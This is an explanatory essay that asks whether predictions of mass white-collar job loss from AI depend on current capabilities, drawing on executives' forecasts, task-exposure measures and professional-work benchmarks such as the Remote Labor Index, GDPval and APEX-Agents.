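# Does the Case for Mass White-Collar Job Loss Rest on What AI Can Do Now?

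## What does the argument for mass white-collar job loss claim?

White-collar work is paid work done mostly at a desk with documents, figures and messages, such as bookkeeping, claims handling, legal research and programming. Since 2025 several heads of AI companies have predicted that artificial intelligence will remove a large part of it within a few years. They have in mind large language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue almost any passage plausibly, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. A plain chatbot only produces text, so a person still has to send the email it drafts. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by using software tools. It can open files, search a database, fill in a form and pick the next step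 from the result, so it might handle the whole email exchange.

### Tasks and jobs, automation and augmentation

Economists who study technology usually break an occupation down into tasks, the individual activities that make up the job. The US Labor Department's O\*NET catalogue lists the tasks of each occupation. An accounts payable clerk, for example, handles a company's payments to its suppliers. The clerk enters invoices into the accounting system, checks each one against the purchase order, answers suppliers who ask why a payment is late, chases managers for missing approvals, and works out what to do about a bill that looks wrong.

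AI can enter this job in two ways. The first is automation, in which AI does a task without a person, as when software reads the invoices and posts them. The second is augmentation, in which AI helps a person who still does the task, as when the clerk asks a model to draft a reply to an angry supplier, then corrects the draft and sends it. Anthropic sorts its users' conversations the same way, counting a request to translate something into French as automation and a request to write a report together as augmentation. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, augmentation made up 52% of the work on the Claude site in the company's latest sample, down from 57% in January 2025. These figures cover conversations with only one chatbot, so they are weak evidence of how work divides across the whole economy.

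Neither word specifies what happens to the clerk. Once software keys the invoices, the company might keep all its clerks and have them resolve more disputes, or it might let the department shrink as people leave. Displacement means the loss of a job, or of an opening that would have existed, because AI does the work. A firm can therefore displace many workers without laying anyone off, by hiring fewer people.

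### Amodei's prediction and its later versions

The best-known prediction comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an interview that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) published in May, he said that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields including technology, finance, law and consulting, and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. That puts the predicted losses between May 2026 and May 2030. Unemployment was around 4% at the time of the interview, as Fortune (2025) noted. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise to 10–20% would put very roughly 10 to 27 million more people out of work.

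These are two separate claims, because half of junior office jobs could disappear with little change in unemployment if the people who would have held them found other work. The first claim is harder to check than the second, since Axios neither defined "entry-level" nor said how many such jobs there are.

Axios also described how the loss would happen. AI companies would keep improving their models while the government and most of the public took little notice. Then, almost overnight, employers would see how much they could save, stop opening new positions and filling vacancies, and finally replace existing staff with agents. Anthropic had found that people at the time used AI models mainly to augment their work, but Amodei expected firms to shift towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less".

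In January 2026 Amodei repeated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* and explained his reasoning. AI, he wrote, is a "general labor substitute for humans", not just a replacement for particular jobs. When machinery took over farm work, farmers could move to factories, but a system that matches the general range of human mental abilities would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared. The forecast depends on what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. He thought it might be only one or two years away, but allowed up to five years for the job losses because many firms adopt technology slowly.

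Dario Amodei's tone was different in May 2026, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry in New York. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". He said the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. The idea draws on the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that total coal consumption rose as steam engines used coal more efficiently, because people found more uses for cheaper power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, took the remark as a change of narrative.

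The change looks smaller when compared with the January essay, which contains the same arithmetic. Amodei wrote there that when machines do 90% of the farming, farmers can do ten times as much of the remaining work. But he treated this as a middle stage, which ends when machines do nearly everything and farm employment collapses. In May he added that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies", and that such strain might greatly disrupt an economy.

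A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts, and said that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". "Enduring" goes further than the original forecast, which did not say how long unemployment would last. But he gave no percentage or date for the job loss. His proposed policies range from wage insurance, which pays people part or all of the difference when they have to take a lower-paying job, to a universal basic income if demand for labour falls permanently.

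Anthropic's own position is even less specific. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company prepares for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10% or an unprecedented level, and says some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much". In September 2026 it outlined how the US job market could change under three levels of disruption, which Jassem (2026) covered in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. Not everyone at Anthropic shares its chief executive's alarm. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, had seen no material rise in unemployment from AI so far, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*.

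### Other forecasters and a sceptic

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a shorter deadline. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks. Referring to the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, he said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, broadened his prediction to all white-collar work.

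In June, Suleyman objected to that kind of reading on the podcast Decoder, saying "I said 'tasks'," according to CXM's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction*. His February sentence did say tasks, though Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treated the objection as a retraction. He had left open whether a lawyer whose tasks are mostly automated still has a job.

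In 2025, Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, predicted that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs in the United States, a broader claim than Amodei's because it was not limited to junior jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong about this." In the same week, Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah spoke of a "real possibility" that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

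The most prominent sceptic among AI researchers is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In April 2026 he wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market" (Business Today, 2026). He included himself among the AI researchers people should ignore on this subject, and told them to listen to labour economists instead. In remarks reproduced in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong*, he argued that technology has always made people more productive and wiped out some professions but "has never caused long-term mass unemployment", and that AI is no different in kind.

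In May, LeCun flatly denied that AI would eliminate 20% of jobs. He added that AI chief executives have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He also called the warnings "extremely destructive", Fortune (2026) reported. The charge of self-interest is a reason to check what the executives say, but it does not show that they are mistaken. Amodei has also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, which he admits is against his economic interest.

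### The five premises

The forecasts differ in size and date, but anyone who predicts mass unemployment from AI needs all of the following.

1. AI can do the tasks that make up white-collar jobs.
2. It does them reliably inside firms.
3. Firms adopt it.
4. Firms use it to replace labour instead of to raise output.
5. Displaced workers are not absorbed elsewhere.

The first four are enough for the loss of half of the entry-level jobs. Unemployment of 10–20% needs the fifth as well.

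Tests bear most directly on premise 1. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which AI systems get a score, and some benchmarks compare AI's work with that of paid professionals. Researchers also estimate an occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could speed up or perform. The difference between most tasks and all of them matters a great deal, because if a system handles four of the clerk's five tasks, the company still needs a clerk. According to Lichtenberg's account of Anthropic's research, there is no job in O\*NET for which Claude handles every task. That finding presumably reflects what people use Claude for, so Claude may be able to do more.

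Premise 2 is a separate matter because a test usually provides a complete assignment, while work at a firm involves missing documents, old software and customers who change their minds. The useful evidence comes from workplaces, including how often the system makes mistakes, how long people spend checking its work, and how far its results fall below its test scores (the deployment gap). McCrory told Axios that Claude "tends to struggle most" with the most complex tasks people bring to it. Amodei argues in the January essay that gaps of this kind close quickly, often within months, because developers collect the tasks a model fails at and train the next model on them.

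Evidence for the third premise, adoption, would include surveys of firms, company spending, and the number of agents in regular use. Stated intentions are weaker evidence. Axios reported in 2025 that all of the scores of chief executives it had talked to were trying to work out when AI could displace workers, and that its own managers had to explain why AI would not be doing a job before they could fill it. Cost can also slow adoption. By May 2026, Uber's chief operating officer was saying that AI costs were getting "harder to justify".

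The clerk example helps explain premise 4. If software takes over 90% of the work in a department of ten, one clerk could process what ten did before, and the other nine would all keep their jobs only if the company found ten times as much for the department to do. Cheaper invoice processing probably does not create many more invoices, but cheaper legal advice might well create more clients. Lichtenberg uses law to illustrate how the Jevons effect could leave the world with more lawyers. Amodei told the New York audience that companies "have a choice" between doing the same with less and doing more with the same. Comparing headcount and output at firms that adopt AI with those at similar firms that do not would help test this premise.

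The relevant evidence for premise 5 is what happens to people after they lose their jobs or fail to get a first one: how long they search, what the next job pays, and whether unemployment rises in the occupations where AI does the most work. Amodei and LeCun both accept that earlier technologies destroyed occupations and that workers eventually moved on, and Amodei himself notes that 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago. But Amodei expects AI to break this pattern, and LeCun does not. Amodei argues that AI would reach finance, consulting and law all at once, so a junior analyst could not simply switch to a neighbouring profession. The economist Kathryn Edwards, in an interview with the technology newsletter Platformer, objected to employers writing off American workers as people who could never work again, though she also thinks the country is badly unprepared for mass unemployment.

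### What AI can do now and what it may do later

Each premise can be read as a claim about the present or the future, which gives two versions of the argument. The first rests on the present-capability claim that AI systems available now can already do the work in question, and it predicts that the jobs will go as soon as firms catch up. The second is a projection about future jobs that assumes AI will improve or spread further. If the systems of 2026 can already replace junior staff, the effect should be visible at firms that have adopted them thoroughly. A calm labour market in 2026 therefore counts much more against the first version than against a projection for 2030, which depends on whether and when the expected improvement happens.

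Amodei's forecast is a projection. In the January essay he complained that some readers had missed the one-to-five-year range and thought he was saying that AI is displacing jobs right now, "which I agree it is likely not". His May and June 2026 statements are also projections, and the May one is about what happens if 90% of a job is automated. But he has also made a claim about what AI can do now. Rude Vulture's *AI Could Eliminate Half of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* quotes him saying in late 2025 that AI models are "already quite good at" a lot of what entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial professionals do. This supports the first premise for part of the work in those jobs, but it doesn't support the other four. A listener who heard it next to the forecast could easily take the two for one claim.

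Suleyman's February statement is also a projection, though its deadline is close enough to make it sound like a description of the present. He described the shift as already under way in software, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Farley and Olah both spoke about the future. Altman has made claims about both the present and the future. In June 2025 he compared AI to interns and entry-level workers, which was a claim about what it could do at the time. In May 2026 he took back an expectation about jobs, but he did not say that the comparison with interns had been wrong. LeCun disputes Amodei's projection, chiefly its last step, since a historical argument about unemployment would hold even if AI could already do everything a junior analyst does.

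## What do measures of exposure to AI show?

Much of the evidence for the first premise, that AI can do the tasks that make up white-collar jobs, consists of exposure scores. Researchers produce a score by rating each task in an occupation and averaging the ratings. They can then rank occupations, such as paralegals and plumbers, or count the workers whose occupations score above some threshold. Readers can easily mistake the score for the share of a job that AI could take over.

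### The 2023 ratings

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, produced the scores on which most later work builds. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team assessed whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a person needs for each of about 19,000 tasks in O\*NET, with no loss of quality. They counted quality as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice, or not care, that a model had helped.

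A task scores 1 if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could by itself halve the time the task takes. It scores 0.5 if the chatbot could do so only with additional software that developers could build on top of it, for example to look up information the model lacks or to process images. Every other task scores 0. An occupation's score, called β (beta), is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

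β gives half credit to tasks that need additional software, to account for the extra investment, but the ratings don't determine that the weight should be 0.5. Eloundou and colleagues therefore also published α, which gives these tasks no credit, and ζ, which gives them full credit. Based on their human raters' judgments, the average occupation has an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46. Only 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone, but the figure is up to 49% with all the software that developers might add.

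The raters were the authors, annotators with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models, and an early version of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. Human and GPT-4 ratings agreed about 66% of the time on β. As the authors acknowledge, the annotators knew the models better than the occupations, and a few results look odd (barbers came out with fairly high exposure). Using GPT-4 also means trusting a chatbot to assess its own abilities, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* lists among the assumptions behind exposure scores.

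### Observed exposure

The 2023 ratings concern what a model could speed up in principle. Two Anthropic researchers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, set out to measure which of those tasks people already give to AI at work. They used Claude traffic from August and November 2025, both conversations on the Claude site and requests through the API, the interface that lets firms build Claude into their own software. Anthropic matches this traffic to O\*NET tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write the rule for a single task as a product of three terms:

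observed score = (1 if the task has at least 100 work-related uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if its β is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × *a*

The last term, *a*, is 1 when the use is fully automated and 0.5 when it is purely augmentative. One hundred uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by Claude's estimate of the share of working time it takes up.

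Suppose a clerk spends half the week keying documents, a fifth checking them, and the rest on calls and filing. Suppose also that people use Claude to automate the keying and to help with the checking, and that no use of it shows up for calls or filing.

| Task | Share of week | β | Use of Claude | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keying documents | 50% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Checking documents | 20% | 1 | Augmented | 0.5 |
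| Calls and filing | 30% | 0.5 | None seen | 0 |

If theoretical exposure is also weighted by time, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.60. The clerk's theoretical score also depends on the credit given to tool-dependent tasks, and would be 0.70 under α and 1.00 under ζ.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%. Customer service representatives follow at 70%, according to The Decoder, and data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with zero observed exposure. For computer and mathematical occupations as a group, Massenkoff and McCrory put theoretical exposure at 94% and observed exposure at 33%.

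Part of that gap comes from how the two figures weight tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory call the 94% a β figure, but they also describe it as the share of tasks that language models could theoretically perform. If it counted tool-dependent tasks at half weight, at least 88% of computing work would have to consist of tasks that people could do in half the time with a 2023 chatbot alone. That seems too high when the average across all occupations was 14%, so the 94% probably counts tool-dependent tasks in full. The 33% counts augmented tasks at only half weight. If programmers and their colleagues used Claude as an assistant on every exposed task and automated none, the group's observed exposure would be only about 47%.

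Massenkoff and McCrory list model limitations, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a person to verify the output as possible causes of the rest of the gap. Their example is authorising drug refills, a pharmacy task with a β of 1 that they had never seen Claude do. For the argument about jobs, model limitations count against premise 1 or premise 2, while legal constraints and missing software only delay premise 3. The gap alone does not show how much each cause contributes. Massenkoff and McCrory project that observed use will grow until it covers the theoretical area.

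Once a task passes 100 uses it counts in full, whether one office in a thousand has handed it over or all of them have, so a score of 67% does not mean that Claude does two-thirds of America's data entry. Anthropic also cannot tell what job a user has, so a marketing manager who asks Claude for a short program adds to the count for programmers' tasks. Its definition of automation is loose too. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classes it as automation when a user asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version, although that person is reading every draft. All of this makes observed exposure look closer to replacement than it is.

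### Microsoft's measure

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, builds an exposure score from about 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. The researchers matched the conversations to 332 broad work activities that O\*NET lists across occupations, such as responding to customer inquiries. They did this separately for what the user was trying to do and what the AI did. If someone asks how to mend a printer, the user's goal is repairing equipment, while the AI's action is explaining something technical. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no activities in common.

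An activity counts if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate its contribution to an occupation's score by multiplying its importance to the occupation by how often Copilot completed the user's task and how often Copilot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If Copilot completed 80% of requests and showed that ability in half of the conversations, the activity would contribute 0.4 times its importance. The researchers average the user-side and AI-side scores to get what they call an AI applicability score.

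Information and record clerks, the group that includes customer service representatives, scored 0.33, computer occupations 0.29, and home health aides and nursing assistants 0.04. The levels mean little in themselves, because the researchers chose the 0.05% cut-off so that as few occupations as possible would have either none or all of their activities covered, and a different cut-off would change every score. The ranking is more reliable, and has a correlation of 0.73 with the 2023 ratings. This is decent evidence that office work is generally more exposed than physical work, though the two measures are not fully independent because both rely on O\*NET's descriptions of jobs. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) makes the same point about the 2023 ratings and another widely used index.

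The measures can disagree widely about particular occupations. Microsoft's score for legal support workers, a group made up largely of paralegals, is 0.06, about the same as for construction helpers. Mouchel and colleagues give paralegals 0.86 in one version of their 2026 index, up from 0.53 in the 2023 ratings. Either number alone would be almost no use to someone deciding whether to train as a paralegal. Microsoft's score is probably low because few people brought legal work to a free chatbot in 2024, so the activities that fill a paralegal's day fell below its cut-off.

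### From a score to a lost job

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure to AI as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects". Tomlinson and colleagues say it would be a mistake to infer job losses from their scores, even for occupations where the AI does much of the work itself. Economists nonetheless "habitually equate" exposure with job loss, according to lecture slides from an economics course at MIT (2026).

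The clerk's theoretical exposure is 0.85, but the minimum saving is only 35% of the week. Keying and checking take up 70% of the week and have a β of 1, which means that a chatbot could at least halve the time they need. The saving could be larger, because the ratings don't distinguish tasks that AI can do in half the time from tasks it can do entirely. The score also doesn't measure whether the firm would then employ fewer clerks, which depends on premise 4. Reading exposure as the share of jobs that will disappear overstates the case for mass job loss.

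Task scores also leave out the "connecting glue" between tasks, which Tomlinson and colleagues point out is part of what makes a worker valuable. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks doesn't accurately describe how people do most of a job.

Exposure measures also leave out cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) applies the idea of exposure to physical work. It estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Language models are presumably much cheaper to deploy than robots, so the same delay is unlikely in offices. Still, the robot estimates show that high exposure can coexist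 with almost no replacement.

### The age of the ratings

The 2023 ratings assumed a model that could take in no more than 2,000 words at a time and lacked information about recent events. Current agents can search the web, work through long files and operate office software, so the ratings should understate how much AI can do now. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi write in an earlier paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, that the validity of such scores ["decays rapidly"](#) as models improve.

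Mouchel and colleagues have since had seven newer AI models re-rate nearly 19,000 task entries, assuming a 2026-style agent. The table shows how the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 changes with the credit given to tool-dependent tasks.

| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
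| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The 2023 ratings seem to understate what AI can now do without further software, and the number of highly exposed workers on that measure more than doubles under the 2026 ratings. But the 2023 ratings may overstate what extra software would add. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in the tool-dependent class, where AI would help only if suitable software were built, while the newer models put only 12–24% there. The 2026 ratings may be cautious, because fairly small models were judging the abilities of much larger ones.

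The 2023 total ranges from 5.5 to 74.1 million workers depending on how much credit unbuilt software gets, and Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much is right. The top row is close to a claim about what AI can do now, while the bottom row includes a projection about software, so citing the 74 million as what AI can do today mixes the two.

The old ratings also affect observed exposure, because a task rated 0 in 2023 can't count toward it, however often people now use Claude for that task. So far this has had little effect, since such tasks make up only 3% of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory observed. It would matter more if agents began doing work that was rated 0 in 2023.

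### One company's users

Anthropic can observe only its own customers, so its data leave out a lawyer who uses a specialist legal service or a firm that runs its customer support on another company's model. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match have any observed use. The rest may have none because AI cannot do them, because nobody has tried, or because people do them with something other than Claude. Leaving out other companies' AI makes observed exposure too low for the economy as a whole, so the 33% is weaker evidence that AI does little computing work.

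It also distorts the ranking, because Claude is especially popular with programmers and their tasks therefore pass the 100-use threshold easily. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a comparison of ten measures based on platform data, attributes changes in a score between editions partly to changes in who uses the platform. A rise in observed exposure is therefore weak evidence that AI has become more capable.

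Surveys provide a check that does not depend on one company's records. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers and found that adoption of generative AI was highest in management and professional occupations, especially business, finance and computing. This broadly agrees with the platform data on which kinds of work use AI most.

The newest edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, from June 2026, adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. They were asked what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, a more direct question about automation than the 2023 one. Their answers were higher than observed exposure for their occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put the present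 share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did, which fits the claim that junior jobs are the most vulnerable. But the respondents were regular Claude users, and 30% of them work in computing, which accounts for 4% of US jobs. They probably have more faith in AI than their colleagues and more experience of where it works.

Data in the same report suggest that observed exposure may rise quickly even if the models stay the same. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in the chat products, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, the median session that produces a blog post or article has a single human instruction. Much the same task therefore moves from augmentation towards automation when the user switches to an agent. The published scores are based on traffic from 2025, before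 much of that switch.

Observed exposure is somewhat related to official job projections. Massenkoff and McCrory compared it with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure went with 0.6 points less projected growth, while β alone showed no such relationship. For data entry keyers, whose observed exposure is 67%, that implies about 4 points less growth over the decade than in an occupation with no observed exposure. The projections are forecasts with a poor record of improving on past trends, and Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. Even if the projections are right, a difference of 4 points over ten years is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs in five years.

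## How much professional work can current models do in tests?

Work benchmarks directly test how good AI's work is, whereas exposure scores provide little evidence of it. Researchers collect assignments of the kind that employers and clients pay for, have AI agents do them, and compare the results with a professional's work or with a marking scheme. In 2026, the best published results showed AI doing at least as well as a professional about 16% of the time on one such test and 74% of the time on another.

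### The Remote Labor Index

The 16% comes from the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the test from jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. Most of its 240 projects are samples of past work that the team bought from experienced freelancers it found through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace.

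Each project has a written brief, the client's input files and the version the freelancer delivered. One task is to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company from only a voice recording. The projects took freelancers a mean of 29 hours and cost a mean of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

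The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version, which human evaluators compare with the freelancer's. They choose one of three verdicts: the AI's work is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it, it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and the client would accept it, or it does that and is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive either of the last two verdicts. No verdict covers work that is a bit worse than the freelancer's but that a client would still take at a lower price, so the automation rate may understate how much AI work clients would buy.

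Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but agreement that high could arise by chance. When 97.5% of the work fails, two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

At launch the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By February 2026 the record was only about 4%. The July update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since.

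Fable 5's first published score was slightly higher, at 16.1%. Evaluators had judged 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. That score corresponds to 35 passes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% figure matches 38 passes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the run later and passed three more projects.

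The agents in the July round also had more time and software than the first ones. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, note that the first agents had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software. By July an agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. The Center had also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back until the critic approves it or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text.

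The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better test conditions. More time and software alone can't explain much of it, because Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more programs and still scored only 4%. The changed conditions matter little for what AI can do now, since a firm could set up a critic too, but they make the trend an unreliable guide to how quickly the models themselves are improving.

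If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, its 240 attempts would have cost $36,000 and produced 38 acceptable pieces of work. That is about $950 each, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The true cost is lower, because the Center set the caps high enough that few runs would reach them. But a client would also have to pick out the 38 acceptable pieces from the 240 attempts.

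Judging whether a client would accept an AI's work is hard to automate, as the Center learned when it built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened both versions of a project in the proper programs and decided whether the AI's was acceptable. The Center tuned it until its pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. But it passed far too many projects from two newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

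One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how AI judges can score work too high. The task was to redesign a bathroom and produce photorealistic renders of it. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover this, and agents are worst at operating that kind of software. Scores that depend on AI judges may therefore be too high for the newest models, at least for visual work.

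The RLI covers less office work than its name implies. Because evaluators must be able to see or hear the result on a web page, it leans towards design, architecture, animation and audio. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out back-end programming and any project that requires dealing with people. Much of the accounts payable clerk's work, such as chasing managers and answering suppliers, would not qualify. Only 10 projects are public, so outsiders can check little of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page marks it "Not enough info".

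### GDPval and APEX-Agents

OpenAI's GDPval test is much closer to the jobs in the forecasts. It covers 44 occupations that consist largely of digital work, chosen from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that follows World Health Organization standards, and in another, a government service representative answers an enquiry about a retirement savings plan. Professionals need about seven hours per task on average.

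OpenAI grades GDPval by blind comparison. An expert sees two pieces of work for the same task, one by a professional and one by an AI, and picks the better one or calls a tie without knowing which is which. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons the AI wins or ties, so a score of 100% would be well above human level. If 14% of comparisons were ties and the AI were exactly as good as the professionals, it would win 43% and lose 43%, for a headline score of 57%.

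In February 2026 the top score on GDPval was 74%, achieved by GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham. Experts preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, rated it equal to the professional's in 14%, and preferred the professional's in the remaining 26%. Of the three tests Brand and Burnham reviewed, they considered GDPval the closest to saturation, the point at which it would no longer distinguish between good models.

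Later figures come from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training and test material for AI. It scores models on the public GDPval tasks and on its own private extension of them. Its scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 74%, but the two columns can be compared with each other.

| Model | Public GDPval tasks | Mercor's private extension |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
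| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model does worse on the private tasks, by 13 to 27 percentage points. At least part of the drop is probably due to some developers training on the public tasks or on close imitations of them. A difference in difficulty alone would not explain why Fable 5 comes last on the public tasks and first on the private ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash loses more than twice as many points as Fable 5. The right-hand column is therefore a better guide to how AI would handle a new assignment.

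GDPval also has smaller problems. More than half of its tasks depend on web research, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period is over and other people have analysed it.

Mercor also built APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. These are close to the fields where Amodei expects entry-level jobs to disappear. The test has 480 tasks that take an expert about two hours each. One is to calculate the present value of payouts to shareholders if a company turned itself into a real estate investment trust. Another is to determine whether the data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European privacy law.

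The assignments are short, but the agent has to find what it needs in a file system that contains duplicate files, half-finished projects and papers from unrelated clients. An AI system then checks the answer against a list of facts that a correct answer should contain. Checking for a specific figure or legal conclusion makes the kind of error that misled the RLI judge less likely.

Opus 4.6 had the highest score in February 2026, at 30%. Brand and Burnham thought this probably understated the model's ability, because the test made agents use an awkward set of 79 special tools. The tasks may also be harder than everyday work in these professions, since the developers used language models to help make them more difficult.

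Ten months later, a score of 30% is probably out of date. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no GDPval or APEX-Agents result, but it lists other tests of professional work. On one of these, AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. The announcement also shows quick progress in operating ordinary software, which the Center had found to be a weakness of its AI judge. On OSWorld 2.0, which Import AI (2026) describes as a test of multi-step work across several programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

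### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test that was closer to a job trial. It gave six leading models 11 tasks of the kind its own staff do, in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received roughly the background a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

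Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, which means their work met about two-thirds of the requirements. Epoch could hand over a task only if a model scored 100%, and no model did so on any of the 11 tasks. Epoch would have rejected the same work from an employee or sent it back.

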